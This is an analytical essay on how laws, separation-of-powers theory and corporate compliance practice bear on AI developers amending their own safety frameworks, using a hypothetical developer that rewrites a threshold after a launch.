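The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its stated objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

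Unlike SB 53, the Code restricts how far a company can weaken its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". If the best developers required expert testers to fail completely before a release, Norholm might break the Code by accepting partial failure, even if it made the change openly. But this protection could weaken if other developers all loosened their rules together.

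Signatories must record how and why they made every update, with a version number and a date, so Norholm could not avoid giving a reason by calling its change immaterial, as it might in California. A signatory must also confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The text is unclear on whether that deadline applies to later updates. If it does, an amendment twelve days before Heron's launch would be two days late.

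A signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern that the framework is inadequate or that the company is not following it, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Norholm's release on day 1 should therefore prompt an assessment, which Norholm would carry out itself. Signatories also notify the European Commission's AI Office of their framework, so the regulator does not have to rely on whichever version is on the company's website.

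The Code comes closest to separating powers where it sets out responsibilities for managing risk within the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists these as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Owning a risk means managing it, while assurance means checking that others have managed it properly. Approving amendments is not one of these responsibilities. The company must describe how it will determine that an updated framework is "confirmed", but it can choose who confirms it.

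The Code's commitments do not require different people to amend the framework and judge a model under it. Norholm's chief executive could confirm a new version on Monday and accept Heron's risk under it on Tuesday, provided the company had assigned the other responsibilities and the new version was still state of the art.

The Commission has stronger remedies than California's Attorney General. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would cost Norholm much more than a $1 million penalty. Amending the commitment would not necessarily prevent a recall, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act and not from Norholm's commitment.

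### New York copies California, and Illinois adds an auditor

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has almost the same rules on amendment as California's SB 53. A company must comply with its framework and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, so a company that repeatedly breached its framework and then amended it would risk larger penalties than in California.

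An earlier version of the act dealt more directly with who is responsible by requiring companies to designate senior compliance personnel in their safety protocols, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act replaced those protocols with a framework modeled on California's. Companies must still give the state the names of three contacts, but the contacts' job is to answer official inquiries, not to approve amendments or judge compliance.

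The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its transparency and audit requirements begin a year later (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

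The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the official bill text with earlier amendments written in), bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars tying the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the bill's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

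Suppose Norholm released Heron in March 2028, amended its sentence nine days later and was audited in December. The duty to comply applies throughout the year, so the auditor should compare the release with the text in force on the day of release. The bill does not specify this, and an auditor would need a dated copy of each version to make the comparison properly.

The Illinois audit is broader than the yearly review that Anthropic now commissions, which excludes substantive outcomes. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given enough power to the senior staff responsible. An auditor could use that part of the report to criticise a company whose executives both amend and apply its framework. But the law does not prohibit the arrangement, and the auditor cannot stop a release or block an amendment. The developer also chooses its auditor and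 might not rehire a critical one.

### A legal framework and a voluntary one

All these rules apply to the framework a company uses to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known one. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

OpenAI designates the Governance Framework as its "Frontier AI Framework" for California. The Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires and use different definitions of catastrophic risk. It also does not depend on how much computing is used to train a model.

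Keeping two documents has practical advantages. Lawyers can match one to the statutes, while safety staff can try new tests in the other without making each one a legal duty. If breaking any ambitious promise carried a penalty, companies would probably make fewer of them. However, having two documents lets a company put its strictest promises where they are hardest to enforce. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model, for example, is only in the Preparedness Framework.

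SB 53 clearly binds OpenAI to the Governance Framework. One can reasonably argue that it also binds the company to the Preparedness Framework, but this is uncertain. The law defines a framework by its contents, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, rather than by its title. The harms that the Preparedness Framework covers are far above the law's threshold for catastrophic risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, so a court might treat at least that appendix as part of the Governance Framework.

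In OpenAI's favor, SB 53 requires only "a" framework, and OpenAI has designated a document other than the Preparedness Framework to meet that requirement. If a court accepted that choice, California law would not require OpenAI to publish a justification when it amends the Preparedness Framework, and breaking that framework would not by itself bring a penalty. The Midas Project's allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the Preparedness Framework, so whether SB 53 covers that document could have decided the case.

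Even then, OpenAI could not safely misrepresent whether it had followed its voluntary rules, because SB 53 separately bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. The same is true of promises in blog posts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on improving future AI. Unless Anthropic puts that pause in its legal framework, it could probably drop the pause without breaking SB 53, but it could not then claim to be observing it.

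Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made another voluntary promise in September 2026, when they signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor and the committee could both help separate the people who amend a framework from those who judge compliance. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that stopped using its auditor would face no penalty under it. From 2028, however, the Illinois law will require an auditor.

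### Enforcement so far, and what federal law could change

Regulators and courts have had little time to decide cases under these rules. New York's act is not yet in force, Illinois's duty to follow a framework begins in 2028, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. California has the longest-running duty to comply, but the best-known allegation under its law has led to no public finding. A developer's lawyers therefore have to advise on the day 1 breach from the wording of the rules alone.

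Private lawsuits are unlikely to settle these questions soon. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits over violations. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California does not expressly bar them, but only its Attorney General can seek civil penalties. California employees can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation, and the court might then have to consider what the framework required.

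The federal government could also remove the state duties. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the California and New York laws could be prime targets, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If federal law overrode the duties that cover Norholm's sentence, the sentence would again be an ordinary company promise in California, and breaking it would not carry the state's penalty.

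Federal legislation could instead take the decision away from the company. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei called for this on 30 November 2026, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough because one company that fails to follow safety standards could endanger the public. He wants government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models, and regulators to have the power to block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable. He also wants the law to stop companies training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

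Amodei's plan is a chief executive's proposal, not a bill before Congress. If Congress enacted it, Norholm's managers could still rewrite their own sentence twelve days before launch, but a regulator could block Heron under a threshold the managers could not amend.

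## What does separation-of-powers reasoning say about rule-makers who judge?

Constitutional writers have worried for centuries that officials who both make rules and judge cases under them will judge with bias and shape the rules around particular people. A more recent worry is that they will deliberately leave their rules vague. Modern governments nevertheless let the same agencies write rules and decide cases, and American courts have mostly accepted this. The theory is therefore more useful for working out when combining these powers does harm than as a reason to forbid it everywhere.

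### Montesquieu, Madison and the college of physicians

The best-known statement of the argument is in *Of the Constitution of England*, a chapter of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Montesquieu, a former judge, distinguished between making laws, carrying them out and judging disputes. If the same people judged and legislated, he wrote, citizens would face arbitrary control, "for the judge would be then the legislator". He also feared that a monarch or senate with both legislative and executive power would pass tyrannical laws to carry them out tyrannically.

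Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, points out that Montesquieu took much of this from John Locke and from English writers of his own day, though Montesquieu gave the judiciary a new importance. Locke had a slightly different worry, writing in 1689 that lawmakers who also carried out the laws might exempt themselves from obeying them and suit the law to their own advantage, both in writing it and in applying it.

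Locke's version of the argument fits a safety framework better than Montesquieu's. Montesquieu worried mainly about rulers who treat their subjects too harshly. Norholm's managers make rules for themselves, so the danger is that they will be too lenient, and most of the people harmed would be outside the company.

James Madison took up the argument in 1788, while defending the proposed United States Constitution. In *Federalist 47* he called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". But the Constitution mixed those powers, for example by letting the president veto laws. *Federalist 48* argued that some mixing was necessary, because branches with no share in each other's work could not control each other. Madison objected to the same people holding the whole of two powers. On that view, the board's two roles in Anthropic's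 policy, approving the text and sometimes having to consent to a Risk Report, are not a flaw.

Madison did not expect written boundaries to hold by themselves. He wrote in *Federalist 51* that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Each office-holder needs the means and a personal motive to resist the others, and should depend on them as little as possible for appointment and pay.

Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) traces the maxim that nobody should judge their own cause to Roman law and names Bonham's Case (1610) as the leading English precedent. London's college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and it kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that this made the college's officers "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. In *Federalist No. 10*, Madison gave the usual reason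 for the maxim, that a man's interest would bias his judgment and might well corrupt his integrity.

Bias and tailored rules need different remedies, though these writers often treat them as one problem. Bias comes from the judge's stake in the outcome, whoever wrote the rule. Norholm's chief executive would be a biased judge of Heron even under a threshold that a regulator had written, so taking away his power to amend the rules would not remove the bias.

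Tailoring a rule to a case requires some control over the text and knowledge of the case. Legislatures usually write for thousands of future cases that they cannot foresee, which gives them some reason to choose rules they could accept in general. The US Constitution also limits tailoring directly by barring Congress and the states from passing laws that declare a particular person guilty or make past conduct a crime.

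Developers have much less of this protection, because a framework applies to a handful of models a year and its drafters know all of them. A sentence that Norholm rewrites twelve days before a launch is in practice a rule about Heron, even if its wording is general. The argument about tailoring is therefore stronger for an AI developer than for the governments Montesquieu and Madison had in mind.

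### Why an interpreter might prefer a vague rule

The argument about vagueness concerns what rule-makers do long before they have a case to judge. John Manning, a law professor, developed it in 1996 to criticize how American courts treated federal agencies.

Congress passes statutes, and agencies fill in the details with regulations. In *Bowles v. Seminole Rock* (1945), a dispute over a wartime ceiling on the price of crushed stone, the Supreme Court said that an agency's reading of its own regulation should control unless it was "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". The Court repeated this in *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), a case about overtime pay for police in St. Louis. The decision was unanimous, and the justices do not seem to have thought it momentous, according to *Revisiting Seminole Rock* (2018). Lawyers have since called the doctrine *Auer* deference.

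*The Self-Delegation False Alarm* (Walters, 2019) describes Manning's argument, which starts by contrasting agencies with Congress. When Congress writes a vague statute, somebody else decides what it means, so Congress has a reason to be clear about anything it cares about. An agency that writes a vague regulation can decide for itself what the regulation means.

Clear wording can also make more work for the agency. Its staff have to settle the hard cases in advance, and if they later change their minds, they have to amend the regulation formally, which usually means publishing a proposal and considering public comments. Walters cites average times for ten agencies that range from about eight months to just over two years, whereas an agency can in principle issue a letter interpreting an existing rule within days. *Agency Interpretations* (2011) quotes the complaint that agencies can in this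 way amend their "real rules" quickly and cheaply. An agency that foresees this might choose a word like "reasonable" now and decide later what it covers.

The incentive to write vaguely depends on the framework being harder to amend than to interpret. Suppose Norholm's managers are choosing between "substantial help" and "help with two or more of the nine steps". If they can amend the framework whenever they like, the vague phrase gains them little except privacy, because they could change the number instead. The vague phrase is much more useful if the board must approve every amendment but the head of safety still decides what the words mean. The managers would then have a reason to choose it when they first write the framework.

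If a board controls only amendments, executives could therefore be in roughly the position of an agency under *Auer*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is already close to that position, because the RSO needs the board's approval to change the text but not to interpret it. The directors can refuse a vague draft, but they would have to notice the vagueness before a hard case exposed it.

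Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the Court's opinion in *Auer* but later turned against the doctrine, partly under Manning's influence. In a 2013 opinion that Walters quotes, he warned that agencies would write vague rules to keep a flexibility that allowed "'clarification' with retroactive effect".

The Court reconsidered the doctrine in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits from an earlier date, and his case depended on the meaning of "relevant" in a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. Five of the nine justices voted to keep *Auer* deference, but the Court narrowed it, as *Divided Supreme Court Cuts Back Doctrine of Judicial Auer Deference* (2019) reported. Judges must now try every ordinary method of interpretation before they conclude a rule is truly ambiguous. Even then, they should defer only if the agency's reading is reasonable, represents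 its official position, draws on its expertise and reflects considered judgment. They should not defer to a reading that the agency produces for the lawsuit or one that unfairly surprises people who relied on an earlier reading.

Nobody has to apply these conditions to a developer, but they make a useful checklist. OpenAI's narrow reading of its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex was official and drew on expertise. The reading meets the conditions on ambiguity and timing less well, because critics disputed that the framework was ambiguous and OpenAI offered the reading at the same time as the release.

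### Did agencies actually write vaguer rules?

Lawyers and judges argued about Manning's prediction for two decades without testing it. Walters collected 1,218 final rules, totaling about 19 million words, that 28 federal departments, agencies and boards issued between 1982 and 2016. These were the rules with the largest economic effects, generally at least $100 million a year. If Manning was right, agencies should have written more vaguely after *Auer* made judicial deference prominent in 1997.

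Walters used software to score each rule on four measures of vagueness. To check the measures, he gave twelve people some of the sentences with extreme scores, and they could generally tell the vague ones from the clear ones.

| Measure | What raises the score | Average before *Auer* | Average after *Auer* | Change in yearly trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal vagueness | Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.000 |
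| Laxity | More "may" and "should", less "must" and "shall" | −0.603 | −0.462 | −0.031 |
| Cognitive complexity | Tentative, many-sided sentences | −0.208 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Polysemy | Broad words, such as "food" in place of "orange" | 4.63 | 4.40 | −0.011 |

The averages give Manning's side a little support. Rules were laxer after *Auer* than before it, and the difference was statistically significant. But two other measures fell significantly, and the rise in complexity could have been chance.

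A simple comparison of averages can also mislead if the scores were already changing before 1997, so Walters estimated the earlier trend on each measure and tested whether it changed afterwards. The last column gives his results after controlling for differences between departments, the vagueness of each rule's subject and the party in power. Only the change in laxity is statistically significant, and it goes against the prediction. Rules had been getting laxer before *Auer* and became stricter after it.

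Walters also looked at agencies that had recently won cases by relying on *Auer*, since they had the best reason to notice its value. They didn't consistently write vaguer rules over the next two years, although one measure rose as predicted. Many rule drafters may not have had the doctrine in mind. In a survey he cites, only 53% of them knew it by name.

This is good evidence against a large, general effect, but it leaves some room for Manning's argument. Scores for whole documents can miss a single decisive word. If Norholm had put "substantial" into a fifty-page framework, the word would hardly have changed the score from Walters's software, yet the outcome for Heron depends on it. Walters accepts that failing to find an effect does not prove there was none.

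His study has a bigger gap for anyone interested in joined powers. It tests what happened when deference became more prominent, but the agencies in his sample could write and interpret their own rules throughout the period, and *Seminole Rock* had been law since 1945. The study therefore does not compare rule-makers who interpret their own rules with rule-makers who cannot.

Walters's reasons for the result matter as much as the result, because some apply only to government agencies. Agencies want outside firms to obey their regulations, and clear ones are easier to obey. Since 1983, courts have also expected agencies to give detailed reasons for their rules, which is difficult when the rule is vague. Officials may want to bind their successors. And people in agencies, like people elsewhere, rarely plan years ahead to preserve a freedom they may never use.

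The last two reasons could easily apply at Norholm, whose safety staff are busy and would probably like clear instructions. But Norholm is the main company that has to obey its framework, and no court routinely reviews its reasons for choosing a threshold. State laws that enforce a framework's promises even give the company a reason to make those promises vague. Walters's findings are a reason not to assume that executives will write vaguely whenever it benefits them, but they are weaker evidence of how often a developer would do so.

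Anthropic's amendments don't follow one pattern. In 2024 it replaced a fixed safety buffer with informal estimates, but during 2026 it made its threshold for automated research more precise.

### Why governments still join the powers

Duane Larkin, also a doctor, made much the same complaint as Bonham. Wisconsin's medical board had investigated him and planned to hold the hearing on his licence itself. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that combining investigation and judgment did not by itself deny him due process. The justices presumed that board members were honest, and required anyone challenging that presumption to show a real risk of bias or prejudgment.

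The Court has been much less trusting where judges have money at stake. Vermeule cites *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), in which it overturned a conviction because the judge, a village mayor who tried liquor cases, received extra pay only when he convicted. If Norholm's executives own shares that would rise with Heron's launch, they resemble the mayor more than the medical board. The two cases suggest looking at what decision-makers stand to gain before how many jobs they hold.

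Congress dealt with some of the remaining risk by separating staff roles inside each agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, staff who investigate or prosecute a case in a formal hearing may not advise on the decision, and the official who hears the evidence may not report to them. These limits do not apply to the agency's heads, so commissioners can vote to bring a case and later vote on its outcome. A developer could copy this by having Heron's testers report to someone other than the manager responsible for the launch, though the testers and that manager would both still be under the chief executive.

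Some statutes assign rule-making and judging to separate institutions. Kovvali (2013) argues that the separation-of-powers objection to *Auer* has limited reach because only some statutes let one agency both make the law and interpret it. In workplace safety, for example, the Secretary of Labor writes and enforces the standards, while a separate commission decides disputed cases.

But even there, the Supreme Court had to decide whose reading of a standard counted. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), it chose the Secretary's, reasoning that whoever wrote a standard was better placed to reconstruct its purpose. The commission could decide what had happened in a factory, but it had to accept the Secretary's reasonable reading of the rule. A separate compliance officer at Norholm would have a similar problem if she could examine the test results but had to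 accept the head of safety's view of what "that help" means.

Sunstein and Vermeule, who defend the agencies, reply that anyone who took Manning's argument seriously would also have to condemn the ordinary combination of functions in agencies, along with other basic features of modern government. This is a strong objection to treating joined powers as unconstitutional in themselves, but a weaker defence of any particular arrangement, because an arrangement can be common and still be bad.

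Vermeule's 2012 article more directly challenges the maxim that no one should judge their own cause. He calls it a "misleading half-truth" and lists the many places where American public law does not follow it. For example, Supreme Court justices rule on requests that they step aside for bias, and many state legislatures set their own members' pay. He argues that impartiality is one good among several. An impartial decision-maker may cost too much, know too little, weaken an institution that needs its independence, or leave officials with less reason to act.

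Sometimes no impartial person is available. Somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it also decides the limits of their own authority. Vermeule cites James Landis, a defender of the New Deal agencies, who thought that moving cases from agencies to courts would replace the agencies' bias with that of judges who had formed their opinions in an earlier era. Norholm's directors are not impartial about the company's revenue either. A regulator might be biased toward caution, since people would blame it for a disaster but seldom thank it for a useful product.

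A body can also lose its independence after it is created. Arizona had an independent commission draw its electoral districts, and in 2011 the governor and the state senate removed the commission's chair. Vermeule describes this as a rare open confrontation, because the threat of removal is normally enough to influence such bodies quietly. The state's supreme court reinstated the chair later that month, but a developer's internal safety group has no equivalent court to turn to.

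Vermeule concludes that showing that somebody would be judge in their own cause is never enough to defeat a proposal. One must also ask whether the conflict is avoidable and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. This standard is fair, but it doesn't favour combining powers by default. Norholm's executives would still have to show that what they know about Heron is worth the bias, and that a director could not learn enough of it from them.

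### Officials who are bound until they change the rule

American courts have held that officials who can repeal a rule at will must still follow it until they repeal it. These cases suggest what a formal amendment step is worth even when one person controls it.

Joseph Accardi, an immigrant from Italy, faced deportation in the early 1950s and asked the government to suspend it. The Attorney General's own regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to decide such requests using its own judgment. Before the board ruled on Accardi's request, the Attorney General circulated a confidential list of people he wanted to deport that included Accardi. The board refused the request, and Accardi claimed that the list had predetermined its decision.

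In 1954 the Supreme Court sent the case back for a hearing on that claim. The Attorney General had created the board and could have changed the regulations, but the justices said that while the regulations remained in force, he could not sidestep the board or dictate its decision. The ruling gave Accardi the right to have someone check whether the board's members had made up their own minds. He eventually lost, after a lower court found that they had.

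The Watergate scandal was a harder test of the principle. In 1973 the Attorney General appointed Archibald Cox as special prosecutor to investigate President Nixon's administration, under a regulation that allowed Cox to be fired only for "extraordinary improprieties". When Cox demanded recordings of the president's conversations, Nixon ordered him fired. The Attorney General and his deputy left office without carrying out the order, and Robert Bork, the next official in line, fired Cox on 20 October. Bork cancelled the regulation three days later, and within three weeks the Justice Department issued a nearly identical one for a new prosecutor.

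That November, a federal judge ruled the dismissal illegal because the regulation was in force on the day Bork fired Cox. He also called the cancellation a ruse. A higher court later set his ruling aside as moot, so it has little force as precedent. But the sequence closely resembles Norholm releasing Heron on day 1 and rewriting its sentence on day 10.

The new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, went to court for the recordings. Nixon argued that judges had no authority to settle a dispute between a president and a subordinate. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. The Attorney General had issued a regulation giving the prosecutor explicit authority to contest the president's claims of secrecy. He could in theory have amended or revoked it but had not, and until he did, it bound the whole executive branch. The Court ordered Nixon to hand over the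 recordings, and he resigned about two weeks later.

Courts still apply the principle in routine cases. Walters quotes a 1992 appeals court decision that an agency "is itself bound by the rule until that rule is amended or revoked".

So a formal amendment step has some value even if nobody can veto the amendment. It gives subordinates a reason to refuse an order that breaks the current text. It also makes the person at the top act openly and at a known time, which may be harder than giving a quiet instruction. Nixon's officials could have cancelled the second regulation quickly, but after the outcry over Cox they did not.

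At Norholm, a chief executive with full control of the framework could still promise that any change would apply only to later decisions, and that staff would use the old text until the new one was public. Under that promise, he could change the rule on Monday and launch Heron on Tuesday, but he could not launch Heron first and then change the rule to cover the launch. His staff would also know about the change on Monday, before the launch.

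The principle works only if the text limits the person in charge. The Attorney General had delegated the decision in Accardi's case without reserving a right to make it himself. OpenAI's text, by contrast, allows the chief executive to overrule the company's safety advisers. These cases also reached courts that could give orders to the government, whereas a developer's staff have no such court to enforce a purely voluntary promise.

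### Which premises hold inside a company?

Madison's plan depends on rival office-holders who do not owe their jobs to one another. Inside a company, almost everyone below the chief executive, including the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), owes their job to the same few people. Ambition may lead them to agree with the chief executive, so dividing tasks among them helps catch mistakes but can do little to restrain their boss. Madison's rivalry is plausible only between management and people management did not choose, such as directors elected by an outside trust.

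In *Federalist 51* Madison also called dependence on the people the primary control on a government, and described the separation of powers as one of the "auxiliary precautions". A developer is subject to no such primary control. The people Heron might endanger are mostly not Norholm's shareholders, staff or customers, and they can't vote its managers out. Shareholders can vote, but they profit from the launch. Customers can leave, but that helps only if the product harms or offends them. Precautions that Madison considered a backup would therefore have to provide most of the control over a developer.

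However, a company has a check that the American system lacks, because its board can usually dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority and for any reason. Removing a president takes impeachment by the House and a two-thirds vote of the Senate. In this respect a developer resembles a parliamentary government. Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the secret of the English constitution was the nearly complete fusion of its executive and legislative powers. British ministers draft most of the laws they later carry out, and Parliament can remove them. Few people would call that system tyrannical merely for joining those powers.

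The power to dismiss can be weaker in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. All but one of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute was not openly about a safety framework, but later directors at any developer know how it ended. Dismissal is also a drastic response to a doubtful ruling, and a board that thinks Norholm's head of safety has misread two words would be unlikely to fire her for it.

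Britain also has independent judges. Ministers can ask Parliament to change a statute, but if they disagree with a citizen about what the current statute means, a court decides. Most companies have something like a cabinet and a power to dismiss it, but nothing like an independent court. Anthropic's policy, for instance, provides no appeal from the RSO's reading of the existing text.

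## How do corporate compliance functions keep limits out of the hands of those they bind?

Large companies usually have a risk limited by people other than those who profit from taking it, and have auditors check both groups. But the staff who monitor a limit often help write it too, so this design does not fully separate amending a limit from enforcing it. Companies rely on safeguards such as board approval, separate reporting lines and rules about pay. JPMorgan, Enron and Standard & Poor's all had such safeguards, but the limit still failed at each company.

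### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, publishes the best-known version of this design, the three lines model. It released the current version in 2020 and updated it in 2024 to match its new auditing standards.

On a bank's trading desk, for example, the traders are the first line. They choose which risks to take and are responsible for managing them. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line. They might cap the desk's likely daily loss at $10 million, measure its positions every evening and challenge traders who come close to the cap. Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether the traders report their positions accurately and whether the risk specialists act when a desk exceeds its cap, and they take their findings to the board as well as to management.

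The board decides how much risk the company should accept overall, and managers work within that limit. It also protects the auditors from the managers. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and budget, and can meet the head of audit without managers present.

At Norholm, the engineers who built Heron would be in the first line and the head of safety in the second. An internal auditor, who would not decide whether to launch, would check whether the testers' report reached the chief executive unaltered and whether the head of safety had used the sentence in force at the time.

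The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, a guide from December 2020, explains why directors need this help. They meet a few times a year and learn about the company mostly from the managers they supervise. If those managers are committing fraud and the company has no internal audit, the board has to ask those same managers whether its information is correct.

The guide also cites a 2020 survey of fraud cases. Internal audit detected 15% of them and outside auditors 4%, although outside auditors had examined the accounts of 83% of the victims. Victims with internal audit had a median loss about half as large as those without. That comparison is weak evidence, since companies with internal auditors probably differ from the rest in other ways, and the IIA has an interest in promoting its members' work. Tips uncovered 40% of the cases, far more than either kind of auditor, and that may be the most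 useful figure for an AI developer.

### Compliance staff who write the rules they check

The three lines model separates auditors from managers much more sharply than it separates risk specialists from the business. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) allows a company to combine the first two lines, the business and its risk specialists, even in one person, and counts the specialists as part of management wherever they report. A direct line to the board gives a chief risk officer only partial independence.

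The reason is that the specialists make their own decisions when they set limits or write policy, which the IIA's guide calls being "in the kitchen making sausages". Nobody can give an independent opinion on work they are responsible for, so an internal auditor who takes on such work has to find somebody else to audit it. By this standard, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who helps write the policy as well as apply it, is a manager, and somebody else has to provide the independent opinion.

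Bank supervisors accept much the same combination of duties. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees international standards for banks. Its *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) makes senior managers responsible for establishing a compliance policy and the board responsible for approving it. Compliance staff assess whether the bank's procedures are appropriate and propose amendments where necessary. They also answer colleagues' questions about the rules, help write guidance on applying them, and test whether the bank has complied. They therefore hold a share of the power to amend, interpret and enforce. The committee's *Compliance functions* (2026), a shorter restatement of the principles, keeps all of these duties.

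This works better at a bank than it would at an AI developer, because most of the rules that compliance staff enforce come from outside the bank. If a compliance officer rewrites the bank's procedure for spotting money laundering, the law against laundering still applies, and a supervisor can still inspect the bank under it. Norholm's framework is both the procedure and the standard, so if the head of safety gets the sentence about novices changed, there may be no stricter rule that still applies.

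### What protects a compliance officer

The Basel Committee lets compliance staff work closely with the business because it wants them to catch problems early, which requires cooperation. It asks for safeguards to keep this close relationship from doing harm.

Several of these concern the head of compliance. If she is a senior manager, she should have no direct responsibility for a line of business; if not, she should report to a senior manager who has none. She can take a matter straight to the board when necessary. She and her staff can see any records they need and investigate possible breaches on their own initiative. Internal audit reviews their work periodically, so the compliance and audit departments have to be separate.

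The protection against dismissal is weaker. A bank can remove its head of compliance, but it should tell its board and its regulator that she is leaving, and why. A chief executive who expects the regulator to call her afterwards may be less willing to fire her for giving an unwelcome answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer fewer safeguards in their published frameworks. Neither Anthropic's RSO nor the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) have any stated protection against removal, and neither company has an equivalent of the banking supervisor, who must be told the reasons for a departure. Anthropic follows the committee on the most important safeguard, board approval of the policy, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not.

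The committee's advice on pay fits AI developers badly. The committee warns against tying a compliance officer's pay to the results of the business line she watches, but generally accepts pay that depends on those of the whole bank. A large bank has dozens of businesses, so one blocked trade hardly affects her bonus. An AI developer may depend on a few models for most of its income. If Heron is Norholm's main product and Norholm pays its head of safety partly in shares, her pay depends on the launch she is judging, even though the company has followed the committee's advice.

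### JPMorgan changes how it measures a risk

In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what happened in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (March 2013).

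JPMorgan limited the office's value at risk, an estimate of the most it should lose on 19 trading days out of 20, to $95 million. The limit for the whole bank was $125 million. In mid-January the traders' growing positions pushed both the office and the bank over their limits.

The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million, which was a waiver in the terms used for Norholm. Meanwhile the Chief Investment Office was pressing for approval of a new model for calculating value at risk, which staff had already forecast would cut the office's figure by 44%. When the bank began using the model at the end of January, the figure fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the office was back within its limit without having to sell anything. By the end of March the traders had roughly tripled the face value of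 their positions, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The office's limit was still $95 million, so a director who looked only at the limit would have seen no change. But the amount of risk a limit allows depends on how the risk is measured. If the new model gave half the old figure for the same positions, keeping the limit at $95 million had much the same effect as doubling it. A limit that allowed the same amount of risk as before would have been about $47.5 million, and the office was still well over that.

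JPMorgan did require a Model Review Group outside the trading unit to approve the new model, and the group approved it. In January 2013, the bank's own task force reported signs that the group had hurried under pressure from that unit and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. The specialist who designed the model had never built one of this kind. Staff ran it by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look calmer than they were.

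The office also had a respectable argument for a new model. Work on it had begun in 2011, before the breach, and staff believed the old one overstated the risk. They may have been sincere, much as a developer's staff may sincerely think a threshold is badly drafted. But in May the bank abandoned the new model and revised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from the $67 million reported in April to $129 million.

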